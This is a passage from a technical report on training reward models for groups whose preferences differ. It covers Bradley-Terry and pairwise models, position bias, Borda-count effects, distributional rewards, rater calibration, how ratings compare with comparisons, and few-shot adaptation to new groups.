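With a scalar reward, the predictions for A against B and B against C determine the prediction for A against C. If the model predicts that 60 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the reward gap is 0.41 for each pair, so it must predict that 69 per cent prefer A to C. Real groups need not follow this rule. Suppose a group has three factions of equal size, which rank three replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, although each person's ranking is consistent.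 The best a scalar reward can do is give all three replies the same score and predict 50 per cent for every pair, while a pair classifier can predict 67 per cent for each of these preferences. It's hard to say how often such cycles occur with free text. PRISM has one judge per prompt and Community Alignment records only each person's favourite, so neither is well suited to finding them.

A model that reads both responses can also look for specific differences between them. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model matched human choices better when it compared two responses than when it scored each one separately. This advantage may be small for newer models. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a critique of a single response and then score it, and it came close to the leading pairwise models on benchmarks of general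 response quality. Scoring responses separately also takes less computation, since choosing among n responses by comparing pairs can take around n² comparisons.

A pair classifier can also give inconsistent probabilities when the two responses are swapped. With a scalar reward, swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. With a pair classifier, f(r₁, r₂) and f(r₂, r₁) may not. Zhao and colleagues designed their module so that the order of the context examples makes no difference, but this doesn't extend to the order of the two responses within an example.

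The order in which responses are shown can greatly change the judgments of existing pairwise models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that changing the order lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 75.8 to 29.6. Larger models are affected too. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 identified the correct mathematical proof 85 per cent of the time when it came first and 70 per cent when it came second. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality, which is likely when one base model writes all of them. None of these tests used a classifier trained on a group's votes. Training on pairs in random order should reduce the problem.

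The standard remedy is to run both orders and average:

p(r₁ beats r₂) = ½ [f(r₁, r₂) + 1 − f(r₂, r₁)].

Suppose f gives the spiritual reply a 0.80 chance of winning when it comes first, and the secular reply a 0.64 chance when that comes first. The second output implies 0.36 for the spiritual reply, so the average is 0.58. Swapping the replies now gives 0.42 for the secular reply, so the two probabilities sum to 1.

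If the bias adds a constant bonus for the first position to the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), averaging on that scale is better. The log-odds are 1.39 for the spiritual reply and 0.58 for the secular one. Half the difference is 0.41, which converts back to a probability of 0.60 with the bonus removed exactly. Statisticians have long estimated such a bonus directly, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the idea to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work. The model in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* has a similar correction built in. It scores the prompt with the responses in each order and uses the difference between the two scores as its preference, so swapping the responses always reverses the preference.

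Running the classifier on both orders doubles the compute, and averaging the two outputs can't add information missing from them. If a classifier gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first, the average is 0.5 for every pair. *LCES* (2025) used language models to compare student essays. In one dataset, Mistral-7B changed its answer on 51 per cent of pairs when the order was reversed. Correcting for order raised its agreement with human grades only from 0.510 to 0.536, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

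### What a pooled reward model learns when groups disagree

A pooled reward model doesn't take the voter's identity as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model. They proved that the standard loss ranks responses by their average share of votes, known as the Borda count, whatever the hidden context is.

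The proof follows from the training step above. If each response's score can vary freely, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero where the loss is lowest. That slope is the sum, over all alternatives, of the response's predicted share of votes minus its actual share, so its average predicted share must equal its average actual share. The average predicted share is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher average actual share must have a higher score.

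Suppose 60 per cent of users are believers and 40 per cent are secular, and everyone within each group agrees about four replies to the grieving user:

| Reply | Believers' ranking | Secular users' ranking | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sympathy | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Spiritual | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| Secular | 4 | 1 | 40% |
| List of local grief services | 3 | 3 | 33% |

The neutral reply gets 40 per cent of votes against the spiritual reply, 100 per cent against the list and 60 per cent against the secular reply, an average of 67 per cent. The pooled ranking puts the neutral reply first, though it is neither group's favourite, and the list last, though neither group likes it least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards tactical voting. If the believers pretended to prefer the list to the neutral reply, the neutral reply's average would drop to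 47 per cent and the spiritual reply would come first.

Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score, even though it helps the students who need it far more than it inconveniences everyone else.

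Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Suppose 60 people prefer reply A by 1 point each and 40 prefer reply B by 10 points each, so B has the higher average value. If the 60 instead preferred A by 10 points and the 40 preferred B by 1, A would have the higher average, but the vote would still be 60 to 40. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the impossibility result to people who choose with some randomness. They also found that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

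The pooled ranking also depends on how often the base model writes each response. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user are equally common. The first gives three responses values of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2 per cent of the candidates and the other two are equally common, the second response ranks above the first. At 4 per cent the order reverses, although the users' values are unchanged and the data are unlimited. They found the same sensitivity in Pew survey answers about buying an electric car. With values estimated from those answers, a moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed which one ranked first.

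Giving the reward model each voter's group, or training a separate model for each group, removes group membership from the hidden context. In the four-reply example, this would recover both groups' rankings. But members of real groups disagree with each other, and their individual differences remain hidden. A group's reward is then a Borda count of its members' votes, which can still favour compromises and change with the set of candidates.

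### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of values for each response. In one version the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

P(r₁ beats r₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises −log of this probability for each observed choice. The other version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible values. Suppose the spiritual reply has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the neutral reply has 0.3 and 0.2 (invented figures). The model predicts that 54 per cent prefer the spiritual reply, but it also shows that opinions of that reply are much more divided. A cautious developer could score each reply by the value that only a tenth of judgements fall below. This is about −2.1 for the spiritual reply and 0.04 for the neutral one, so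 the neutral reply wins.

They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged some response pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher 25 per cent of the time. The version with a fixed set of values, scored at the lowest 1 per cent of its distribution, reduced this to 13 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the standard model. When scored by their means, both versions did worse than the standard model on the jailbreak prompts, at 31 and 32 per cent, so the benefit came from the cautious scoring. The method also detected the hidden context. In the mean-and-deviation version, the text explained 89 per cent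 of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

The remedy is of limited use for group preferences. A wide distribution shows that people disagree about the spiritual reply but not that believers are the ones who like it, so it can't steer a model towards believers' preferences. Cautious scoring favours whatever offends the fewest people. The formula also treats the values of the two responses as independent, although the same person judges both, and someone who loves the spiritual reply may well dislike the secular one. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the method estimates the distribution accurately.

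Fang and colleagues show that comparisons can't fully determine the distribution. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. To fix this, they add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent of the time. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of about 0.77 and a standard deviation of about 0.91.

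The extra labels consistently improved results on four datasets with divided preferences. However, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the bars reflected those models' standards. To use the method for a group, researchers would need to ask its members which of the two bars each response clears, which amounts to a rating on a three-point scale.

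## Learning a group's reward from ratings, and how ratings differ from comparisons

A reward model can learn from a rating without seeing a second response. The usual method is regression, in which the model predicts the rating and training reduces the squared error. On a scale from 1 to 7, subtracting 1 from a rating and dividing by 6 gives a number a between 0 and 1. When a member of group g gives response r that rating, the loss is

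loss = (σ(r_g(q, r)) − a)².

Here σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained a reward model with a loss of this form.

Suppose a believer rates the spiritual reply 6, so a is 0.83. If the model's reward for that reply is 0.5, its prediction is 0.62, equivalent to a rating of about 4.7, and the loss is 0.04. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward is 2 × (0.62 − 0.83) × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ −0.10, so a gradient step raises the reward. If the believer had given a 3, the step would have lowered it. A rating pulls one reward towards a particular value, so it determines the constant c(q), which comparisons leave undetermined because they only push two rewards apart.

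When many members rate the same response, the prediction with the lowest total loss is their mean rating. A response that half the group rates 7 and the other half rates 3 therefore gets the same reward as one that everybody rates 5.

### What a rating adds

A rating measures how good a response is on its own. If the base model offers a believer two secular replies, a comparison still produces a winner, while low ratings for both show that neither was very good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. The models' predictions typically stayed within that range and kept its meaning, so a developer could discard every response predicted to score below 3, which stands for "mostly helpful". Scores from their best model trained on comparisons ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark and had no such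 fixed meaning.

Ratings also record the size of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two chatbots and three prompts. One chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other is slightly better on the other two. Counting wins favours the second chatbot by two to one, although the medical error matters far more. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal this difference in importance, because an obvious spelling mistake can produce as lopsided a vote as a medical error. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the best model. This is true even for one person's preferences, so the problem is separate from disagreement within a group.

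They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected these amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs, and trained a reward model so that the difference between the two responses' rewards matched the amount. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing between the responses. On new pairs, the model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56 per cent lower than that of a model trained only on choices. The model trained on amounts had an advantage in this test because it was trained to predict them, and the payments were hypothetical.

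Ratings in money are meant to address a problem with ordinary rating scales, whose steps need not be equal. Going from 1 to 2 may matter much more to someone than going from 5 to 6, yet a regression on ratings treats the two steps alike. Money has a different problem in a group, since five dollars means less to a rich member than to a poor one.

### When raters use the scale differently

Some people give an 80 to any acceptable response, while others save it for a remarkable one. Cultures may differ in this way too. In data like PRISM, where only one person judges each prompt, a response's rating depends partly on who rated it.

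Suppose Ana's ratings on a 100-point scale average 80 and Ben's average 50. Ana gives reply A 75, and Ben gives reply B 60. On the raw scores, A looks better. Per-rater centring subtracts each person's average, which leaves −5 for A and +10 for B, so B looks better. Centring assumes that their averages differ only because they use the scale differently. But Ben may have seen worse replies, or he may have rated so few that his average is mostly chance.

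A shrinkage estimate corrects for only part of the difference, and for more of it when there are more ratings to go on. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper whose title stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants. The method starts with one reward model for everyone and fits a line for each rater j:

rating ≈ αⱼ × (reward model's score) + βⱼ.

The slope αⱼ is larger for people who spread their ratings widely, and the offset βⱼ is larger for generous people. Because the line compares Ben's ratings with the model's scores for the same responses, he won't count as harsh merely for seeing responses that the model also scores badly. The method then pulls each rater's offset towards the population's:

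adjusted βⱼ = ωⱼ × (rater's own βⱼ) + (1 − ωⱼ) × (population's β), where ωⱼ = τ²/(τ² + Vⱼ).

Here τ² measures how much people's true offsets vary, and Vⱼ measures the uncertainty in this rater's offset. In PRISM, Raj estimated τ² for offsets at about 116, so people's offsets typically differ from the average by about 11 points. Vⱼ is about 552 divided by the rater's number of ratings. If Ben's ratings run 20 points below the population's line, the method attributes about 11 of those points to him after 6 ratings and 18 after 45 ratings, roughly the average number per person in PRISM. The method treats slopes the same way.

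| Method | Typical error in predicting a new rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinking both the offsets and the slopes reduced the error by 8.6 per cent compared with fitting one line for everyone. Shrinking only the offsets, which is the closest of these methods to centring, reduced it by 7.5 per cent, and shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7 per cent. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, shrinking both reduced the error by 9.7 per cent, but shrinking either one alone increased it, so centring is not always a safe substitute for shrinking both.

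Shrinkage beat separate lines by a small margin on average, but by more for people with few ratings. It beat the common line once a person had given 5 ratings, while separate lines needed about 20. With about 3 ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line, and in the full data it made predictions worse for 28 per cent of raters. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters, because the method pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average. The gain fell to 5.9 per cent in a stricter test that held out whole conversations. An error of 23 points is still large, so rating habits account for only a small part of what makes ratings hard to predict.

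The correction doesn't change which of two responses the model predicts a given person will prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps scores in the same order. The model predicted 68.3 per cent of choices correctly both before and after the correction. Calibration matters for a group reward model because it must combine ratings from different people.

The results also give little evidence that rating habits differ between demographic groups. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted people's slopes and offsets. The only clear link was between gender and offsets, and gender explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in offsets. This doesn't rule out cultural differences, since everyone in PRISM spoke English and took paid studies online, but it is a reason not to assume that a group gives low ratings simply because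 it is strict.

### How centring a group's scores can hide dissatisfaction

Suppose believers' ratings of a chatbot average 3.5 out of 7, and secular users' ratings average 5.5. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether believers are equally satisfied but rate everything 2 points lower, or whether both groups use the scale in the same way and the chatbot serves believers worse.

Centring each group's ratings sets both averages to zero, which assumes the first explanation. If the second is true, centring removes the evidence that believers are getting worse answers. This risk is realistic because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sets of candidate replies seldom included a traditional one.

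Group centring also doesn't help steer a model to one group, because subtracting 3.5 from every score for believers leaves their favourite reply unchanged. It matters only when someone compares or averages scores across groups, and then the difference it removes may be what they need to know.

A safer approach is to correct raters towards their own group's average and leave that average alone. If believers' ratings average 3.5, one believer's average 2.5, and the shrinkage weight is 0.8, the developer would add 0.8 to each of that person's ratings. The group's average would stay close to 3.5. However, if older believers are less satisfied than younger ones, correcting individuals will still partly hide that difference.

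Researchers need outside information to separate rating habits from satisfaction. They could ask both groups to rate a few anchor responses whose quality is not in dispute, such as a correct answer to a sum and a reply to the wrong question. If believers also rate the anchors 2 points lower, the gap probably comes from habit, but if the groups rate them alike, it probably reflects a real difference in satisfaction. The method works only if both groups consider the anchors equally good, so the anchors should have nothing to do with religion.

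### When the majority and the average disagree

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, ratings and comparisons can put different responses first. Suppose 100 members of a group rate two responses from 1 to 7:

| Response | Rating from 70 members | Rating from 30 members | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 4.9 |

A wins 70 per cent of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training puts A's reward 0.85 above B's. Regression on the same members' ratings gives A a reward of −0.13 and B a reward of 0.62. Both models fit their data as well as possible, yet the group would get a different response depending on which model was used. A developer who mistook the regression model's gap of 0.75 for a Bradley-Terry gap would predict that 68 per cent of members prefer B, when only 30 per cent do.

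The case for B is that choosing it over A loses the 70 members only 1 point each and gains the other 30 members 6 points each. The case for A is that most members prefer it, and that one person's 6 points may not mean the same as another's. If the 30 had rated B only 2 points above A, A would have had the higher mean. Members can also exaggerate their ratings. If the 70 learned that the higher mean wins and switched to rating A 7 and B 1, A would win by 5.2 to 2.8. When everyone uses only the two ends of the scale, the response that more members prefer also has the higher mean.

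Choices that seem technical can also change which response wins. Regression that minimises the absolute error instead of the squared error predicts the median rating, which is 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. A also wins if the step from 4 to 5 counts four times as much as any other step, which is conceivable if 4 means "neutral" and 5 means "good".

Centring each member's ratings leaves B ahead by 1.1 points, because everyone rated both responses. With only these two ratings per person, also dividing by their spread turns the ratings back into votes. Each member's favourite becomes +1 and the other response −1, so A averages 0.4 and B −0.4. A spread estimated from many prompts would have a weaker effect, but it would still reduce the influence of members who feel strongly about most things. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their spread. That suits their purpose of recovering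 a single developer's preferences, but in a group it would remove some of the differences in strength of feeling that ratings can reveal.

### How often people's ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the disagreement between ratings and comparisons using real judgements. They had Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. They selected 500 pairs of responses and hired 13 crowdworkers to rate single responses from 1 to 7 and 13 others to compare pairs. Four people judged each response or pair. The researchers asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own opinion.

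The researchers combined the answers of three people per item and converted the ratings into preferences, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. These preferences matched the direct comparisons on only 40.6 per cent of pairs. But the full table of results is less dramatic than that figure suggests:

| Ratings against comparisons | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred | 27.3% |
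| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners in only about 14 per cent of pairs, and most of the other disagreements involved a tie in one format. Ties were more common with ratings (41 per cent of pairs) than with comparisons (31 per cent). Some of the ties in ratings probably came from rounding, since average ratings of 4.67 and 5.33 both round to 5. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time.

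Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people also lowers the match. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking one worker's comparisons against the combined comparisons of three others. They counted half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 40.6 + 45.0/2 ≈ 63 per cent. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because combined answers should be more reliable than one worker's. Still, much of the apparent conflict between ratings and comparisons could be disagreement between people.

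The written explanations suggest that the choice between ratings and comparisons sometimes affects which response people favor. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with a long list of rules. Three raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and gave the second 2, 1 and 2 because it broke most of the rules. Of three other people who compared the responses, two preferred the second. One of them found it more interesting because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". People rating a response alone seem to have checked it against the instructions, while those comparing two flawed responses seem to have looked for differences between them.

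Bansal and colleagues then trained two reward models, one with the regression loss on ratings and one with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons. They used GPT-3.5 for all 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons because human feedback on that scale would have cost too much. GPT-3.5 judged each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie. They dropped ties from the comparison training, which removed nearly half of the pairs.

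Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B to 553 new instructions. Human judges then set these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003:

| System | Win rate when people compared responses |
|---|---|
| Base model, one random response | 33.9% |
| Best of 64, trained on ratings | 39.2% |
| Best of 64, trained on comparisons | 45.1% |

When people rated the responses separately, the gains over the base model were nearly equal, at 5 points for the ratings-trained system and 4.3 for the comparisons-trained one. Each system thus did better than the other under the kind of feedback its reward model was trained on, though barely in human ratings. With 553 instructions, the 5.9-point gap in the table is about equal to the 95 per cent margin of error for two independent samples, so the human results alone are only suggestive.

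Tests with GPT-3.5 as the judge showed the pattern more clearly. In one, both reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss, with the ratings first converted into pairs. The comparison-trained system won 47.3 to 45.0 when GPT-3.5 compared responses, but lost 42.0 to 46.0 when GPT-3.5 rated them. This suggests that the difference came from the judgements, not the loss. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format. The experiment measured general quality, not the preferences of any group, and both language models are now very old.

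### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons from the same people. Annotators rated two responses, then chose between them on a six-step scale that ran from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The two matched much more closely than in the crowdworker study, probably in part because people who have just rated two responses try to choose consistently with their ratings. Comparisons still added detail, since 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings showed a consistent preference for one response.

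Their method of cleaning the data would work badly for group preferences. For each pair, they kept only the three most similar annotator answers. If two annotators thought the first response much better and three thought the second much better, the pair would enter the data as a unanimous strong preference for the second. They also dropped pairs whose remaining answers were widely spread or averaged close to zero. This makes sense when disagreement is noise, but in a divided group it discards the minority's views.

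With 6,766 training pairs, they compared several losses on the same large Llama model. One of them, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m log σ(r(q, winner) − r(q, loser)), where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

A strong preference therefore counts as up to three votes. If the 70 members in the earlier example called A slightly better and the other 30 called B much better, B would win with a weight of 90 to A's 70. Asking people how much better the winner is can bring comparisons closer to ratings.

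| Training | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses all the information collected, including the strength of preferences. Training on both in sequence worked best, and exaggerating the changes made by the second stage raised the score on RewardBench further, to 94.1. These differences are small, since sampling error on the benchmark's 2,985 pairs is about half a point. Each pair has one response that counts as correct, so RewardBench also can't test what happens when most raters prefer one response but the other has the higher average rating.

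Sequential training can move a model's scores off the rating scale, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The model that scored 94.1 learned a scale from 0 to 4 in its first stage, but its final scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between responses widens, even after the preferred response is ahead. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in an image reward model trained on scores and then on about 4,000 preference pairs. A Bradley-Terry-style objective pushed its scores towards the two ends of the scale. Their alternative gives credit once the preferred image is ahead by a set margin, and no more for a wider gap. A similar cap could help a group reward model keep scores that show whether the group is satisfied, but their evidence is only for images.

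*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to combine the two approaches by proving that a smaller squared error on individual scores lowers an upper limit on the error in pairwise predictions. For example, if every score is within 0.1 of the truth, the model can't reverse any pair whose true scores differ by more than 0.2. The proof assumes that the same true scores underlie both the ratings and the comparisons. No such scores exist for responses A and B, so a model that predicts their mean ratings perfectly is wrong about which response the majority prefers.

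Training one reward on both kinds of feedback at once would force a choice between them. The simplest combined loss is

(regression loss) + λ × (Bradley-Terry loss),

with each part averaged over the members. For A and B, the ratings pull B's reward above A's and the comparisons pull the other way. B comes first if λ is below about 0.23, and A comes first if it is higher. Developers usually choose such weights by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on a benchmark, which here would settle a dispute between 70 people and 30. A model with two outputs, one for the mean rating and one for the vote, would avoid this, because the developer would have to decide openly which one to use.

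## Adapting a reward model to a new group from a few examples

A developer who wants a reward model for a new group may have only 15 or 20 judgements from it. Training a separate model on so few examples usually works poorly, because the model has far more weights than judgements to set them. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 4,000 features of the response, and the group has supplied 20 comparisons. Unless some of the comparisons are redundant, some set of weights will fit all 20 choices perfectly, whatever the group chose, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned the group's preferences.

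The methods below use data from other groups or people to learn how preferences usually vary. They then need the new group's few judgements only to estimate where that group falls within this variation.

### How the preference module works

Zhao and colleagues' preference module is a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. It takes a group's context examples and new responses as input and predicts a score for each new response. The base model stays unchanged.

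The base model first processes each prompt and response together and produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The average of these lists, the embedding x, summarises the whole text. A 300-token reply therefore takes up one position in the module's input instead of 300.

A context example also has a score y from the group. The module joins x and y into a single input token (x, y), so each score stays attached to its response. A new response enters as (x, 0), with 0 as a placeholder for the missing score.

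Zhao and colleagues removed the information about token position that transformers normally receive, because the order in which a group's judgements are listed is unrelated to its preferences. They also restricted attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from others. Context examples can draw on one another, but a new response can draw only on the context examples. Its predicted score therefore doesn't depend on which other new responses the module is scoring at the same time.

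A simplified module with one attention step would predict a new response's score by averaging the context scores, with more weight on similar responses. Suppose a group gave 0.9 to a response about prayer and 0.3 to a response about time healing. If the module weights these two scores by 0.8 and 0.2 for a new response that mentions God, it predicts a score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The real module has six layers and can learn more complicated rules, including which similarities matter.

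Training repeats the same exercise across many groups:

1. Choose a training group at random.
2. Choose a random number m of its n scored responses as context examples.
3. Hide the scores of the remaining responses and predict them.
4. Adjust the module's weights to increase

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, context examples), summed over the n − m hidden scores.

This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model is trained to adapt to many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Varying m, which ranged from 10 to 100 in the experiments, prepares the module for groups with different amounts of data. For a new group, the developer supplies its context examples and doesn't retrain anything.

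Zhao and colleagues tested several of these choices. The alignment score, which is 1 minus the distance between predicted and actual answer shares, was 0.80 to 0.82 for the module and 0.77 to 0.78 for a conventional transformer with positional encodings and without the restriction on attention. Adding a description of the group, such as its religion or region, lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02. They suggest that the small module, which learns about a group from that group's judgements, lacks the general knowledge to use such labels.

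### The survey results

The main experiments trained the module on 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the groups and tested it on the rest. The embeddings came from two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 2 13B, both now very old. The module used 15 context examples with Alpaca-7B and 20 with Llama 2 13B. Averaged over these settings, its alignment score was 7.1 per cent higher than the next best method's for the 22 US groups and 8.4 per cent higher for the 14 countries.

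For the US groups, the next best method was to fine-tune the language model to adapt from examples in its prompt. On the country data, this took about 4.7 times as long to train as the module. Without such training, putting the examples in the prompt made the US predictions worse than giving no examples. On both datasets, a separate reward model for each group did worse than a separately fine-tuned language model for each group. Zhao and colleagues think this may be due to overfitting.

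The survey task was easier than free text partly because each context example was a share calculated from many people's answers. If 200 members of a group answered each question, the shares for 15 questions would summarise 3,000 answers, and each share would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. One member's comparison of free-text responses is much noisier evidence about the group.

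Every group also answered the same survey questions. The test groups were new, but the module's training data apparently included the training groups' answers to the questions it was tested on, so it could start from those answers and adjust them. With free text, it would have to predict preferences between responses that nobody in any group has judged.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on individuals' answers, without the advantage of averaging. For each of 15 survey topics, they sampled 100 people with 30 answers each, used 12 of each person's answers as context and predicted the other 18. The module again did better than the alternatives, so it can use an individual's answers. The questions were still multiple choice and shared across people.

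### What the free-text version would involve

Zhao and colleagues' appendix on free text gives one untested recipe for comparisons and another for ratings:

| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Context example | Prompt, two responses and the preferred one | Prompt, response and its rating |
| New input | Prompt and two responses | Prompt and one response |
| Output | Probability f that the group prefers r₁ | Predicted rating |
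| Loss | −z log f − (1 − z) log(1 − f), with z = 1 if the group prefers r₁ and 0 otherwise | (predicted rating − actual rating)² |

The appendix lists each column's training type (classification and regression), and the formulas are the usual losses for those types. The appendix doesn't specify how to put two responses into one token. The simplest way is to join both embeddings and the outcome, as (x₁, x₂, outcome). The outcome should then be +1 or −1, because a 0 for "r₂ won" would be identical to the placeholder for an unknown result.

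Averaged embeddings may work less well for long responses. The options for a survey question differ only in the answer, which is a few words such as "a lot". But if two 180-token replies to a 20-token prompt differ only in one 10-token sentence about prayer, that sentence supplies 5 per cent of the tokens in the average. It may have more influence than this, because the base model's numbers for later tokens also reflect earlier ones, but the two embeddings will probably be very similar. On surveys, averaging gave an alignment score of 0.946, compared with 0.903 for using only the last token's numbers, but that ranking might not hold for long text.

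Free text also removes the softmax that turned the module's scores into shares. On a survey question, adding 1 to every option's score leaves the shares unchanged, so the module only has to get the differences between scores right. With ratings of free text, it must also get the overall level right for each prompt. Comparisons avoid this problem but give less information. The shares for a four-option question contain three independent numbers, while one person's comparison contains a single yes or no.

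There may also be too few groups to train on. Even the smallest survey experiment used about nine of the 22 US groups, and Community Alignment covers only five countries. Developers could create more training groups by combining country with age, gender or education, but each group would then have fewer judgements. They could also train the module on individuals, of whom there are many more, and then give it context examples from a group. This would work only if groups differ in roughly the same ways as individuals.

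### Learned vectors and shared reward components

Two other methods learn a short description of each person or group. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, compresses a person's choices into a vector and gives that vector to the reward model along with each response. It resembles the preference module, except that the reward model gets all its information about the person from that one vector. The other method, PAL, describes each person as a mixture of learned prototypes.

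Another approach builds everyone's reward from the same few components:

r_g(q, r) = w₁v₁(q, r) + w₂v₂(q, r) + … + w_K v_K(q, r).

The components v₁ to v_K are reward functions that all groups share, and the weights w₁ to w_K belong to group g. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) use this structure, which both developed for individuals.

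Suppose v₁ measures religious content and v₂ measures brevity. A long spiritual reply scores 1 and 0, and a short secular reply scores 0 and 1. If the believers' weights are 2 and 0.5, the replies get rewards of 2 and 0.5, and the model predicts that 82 per cent of believers prefer the spiritual one. Adapting the model to a new group requires estimating only two weights from that group's comparisons.

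LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, as Freedman (2026) explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. With only the two components above, the model couldn't represent a group that dislikes religious content. It would need another component that rewards secular content. Freedman allows negative weights for this reason. She also keeps the components fixed and fits weights for new participants as a society's values change, so the system can be updated without relearning everything. Her demonstration uses simulated people.

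Training learns unnamed components and each person's weights on them together, from a table of which people preferred which responses. Many combinations of components and weights fit the table equally well. For example, doubling a component and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every reward unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was unstable unless they started from a standard factorisation of the table and penalised large weights.

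Their method also requires different people to judge the same pairs. PRISM doesn't provide this, so they used language models to simulate the participants and add 50 judgements per prompt. Community Alignment's shared prompts would be a more natural source of such judgements.

Once the components are fixed, fitting a new person's weights is ordinary logistic regression. Shenfeld and colleagues also showed each person the pairs whose predictions were most affected by the remaining uncertainty about that person's weights. The model did as well with 15 pairs chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones. The same approach could help a developer who can collect only a few judgements from a group.

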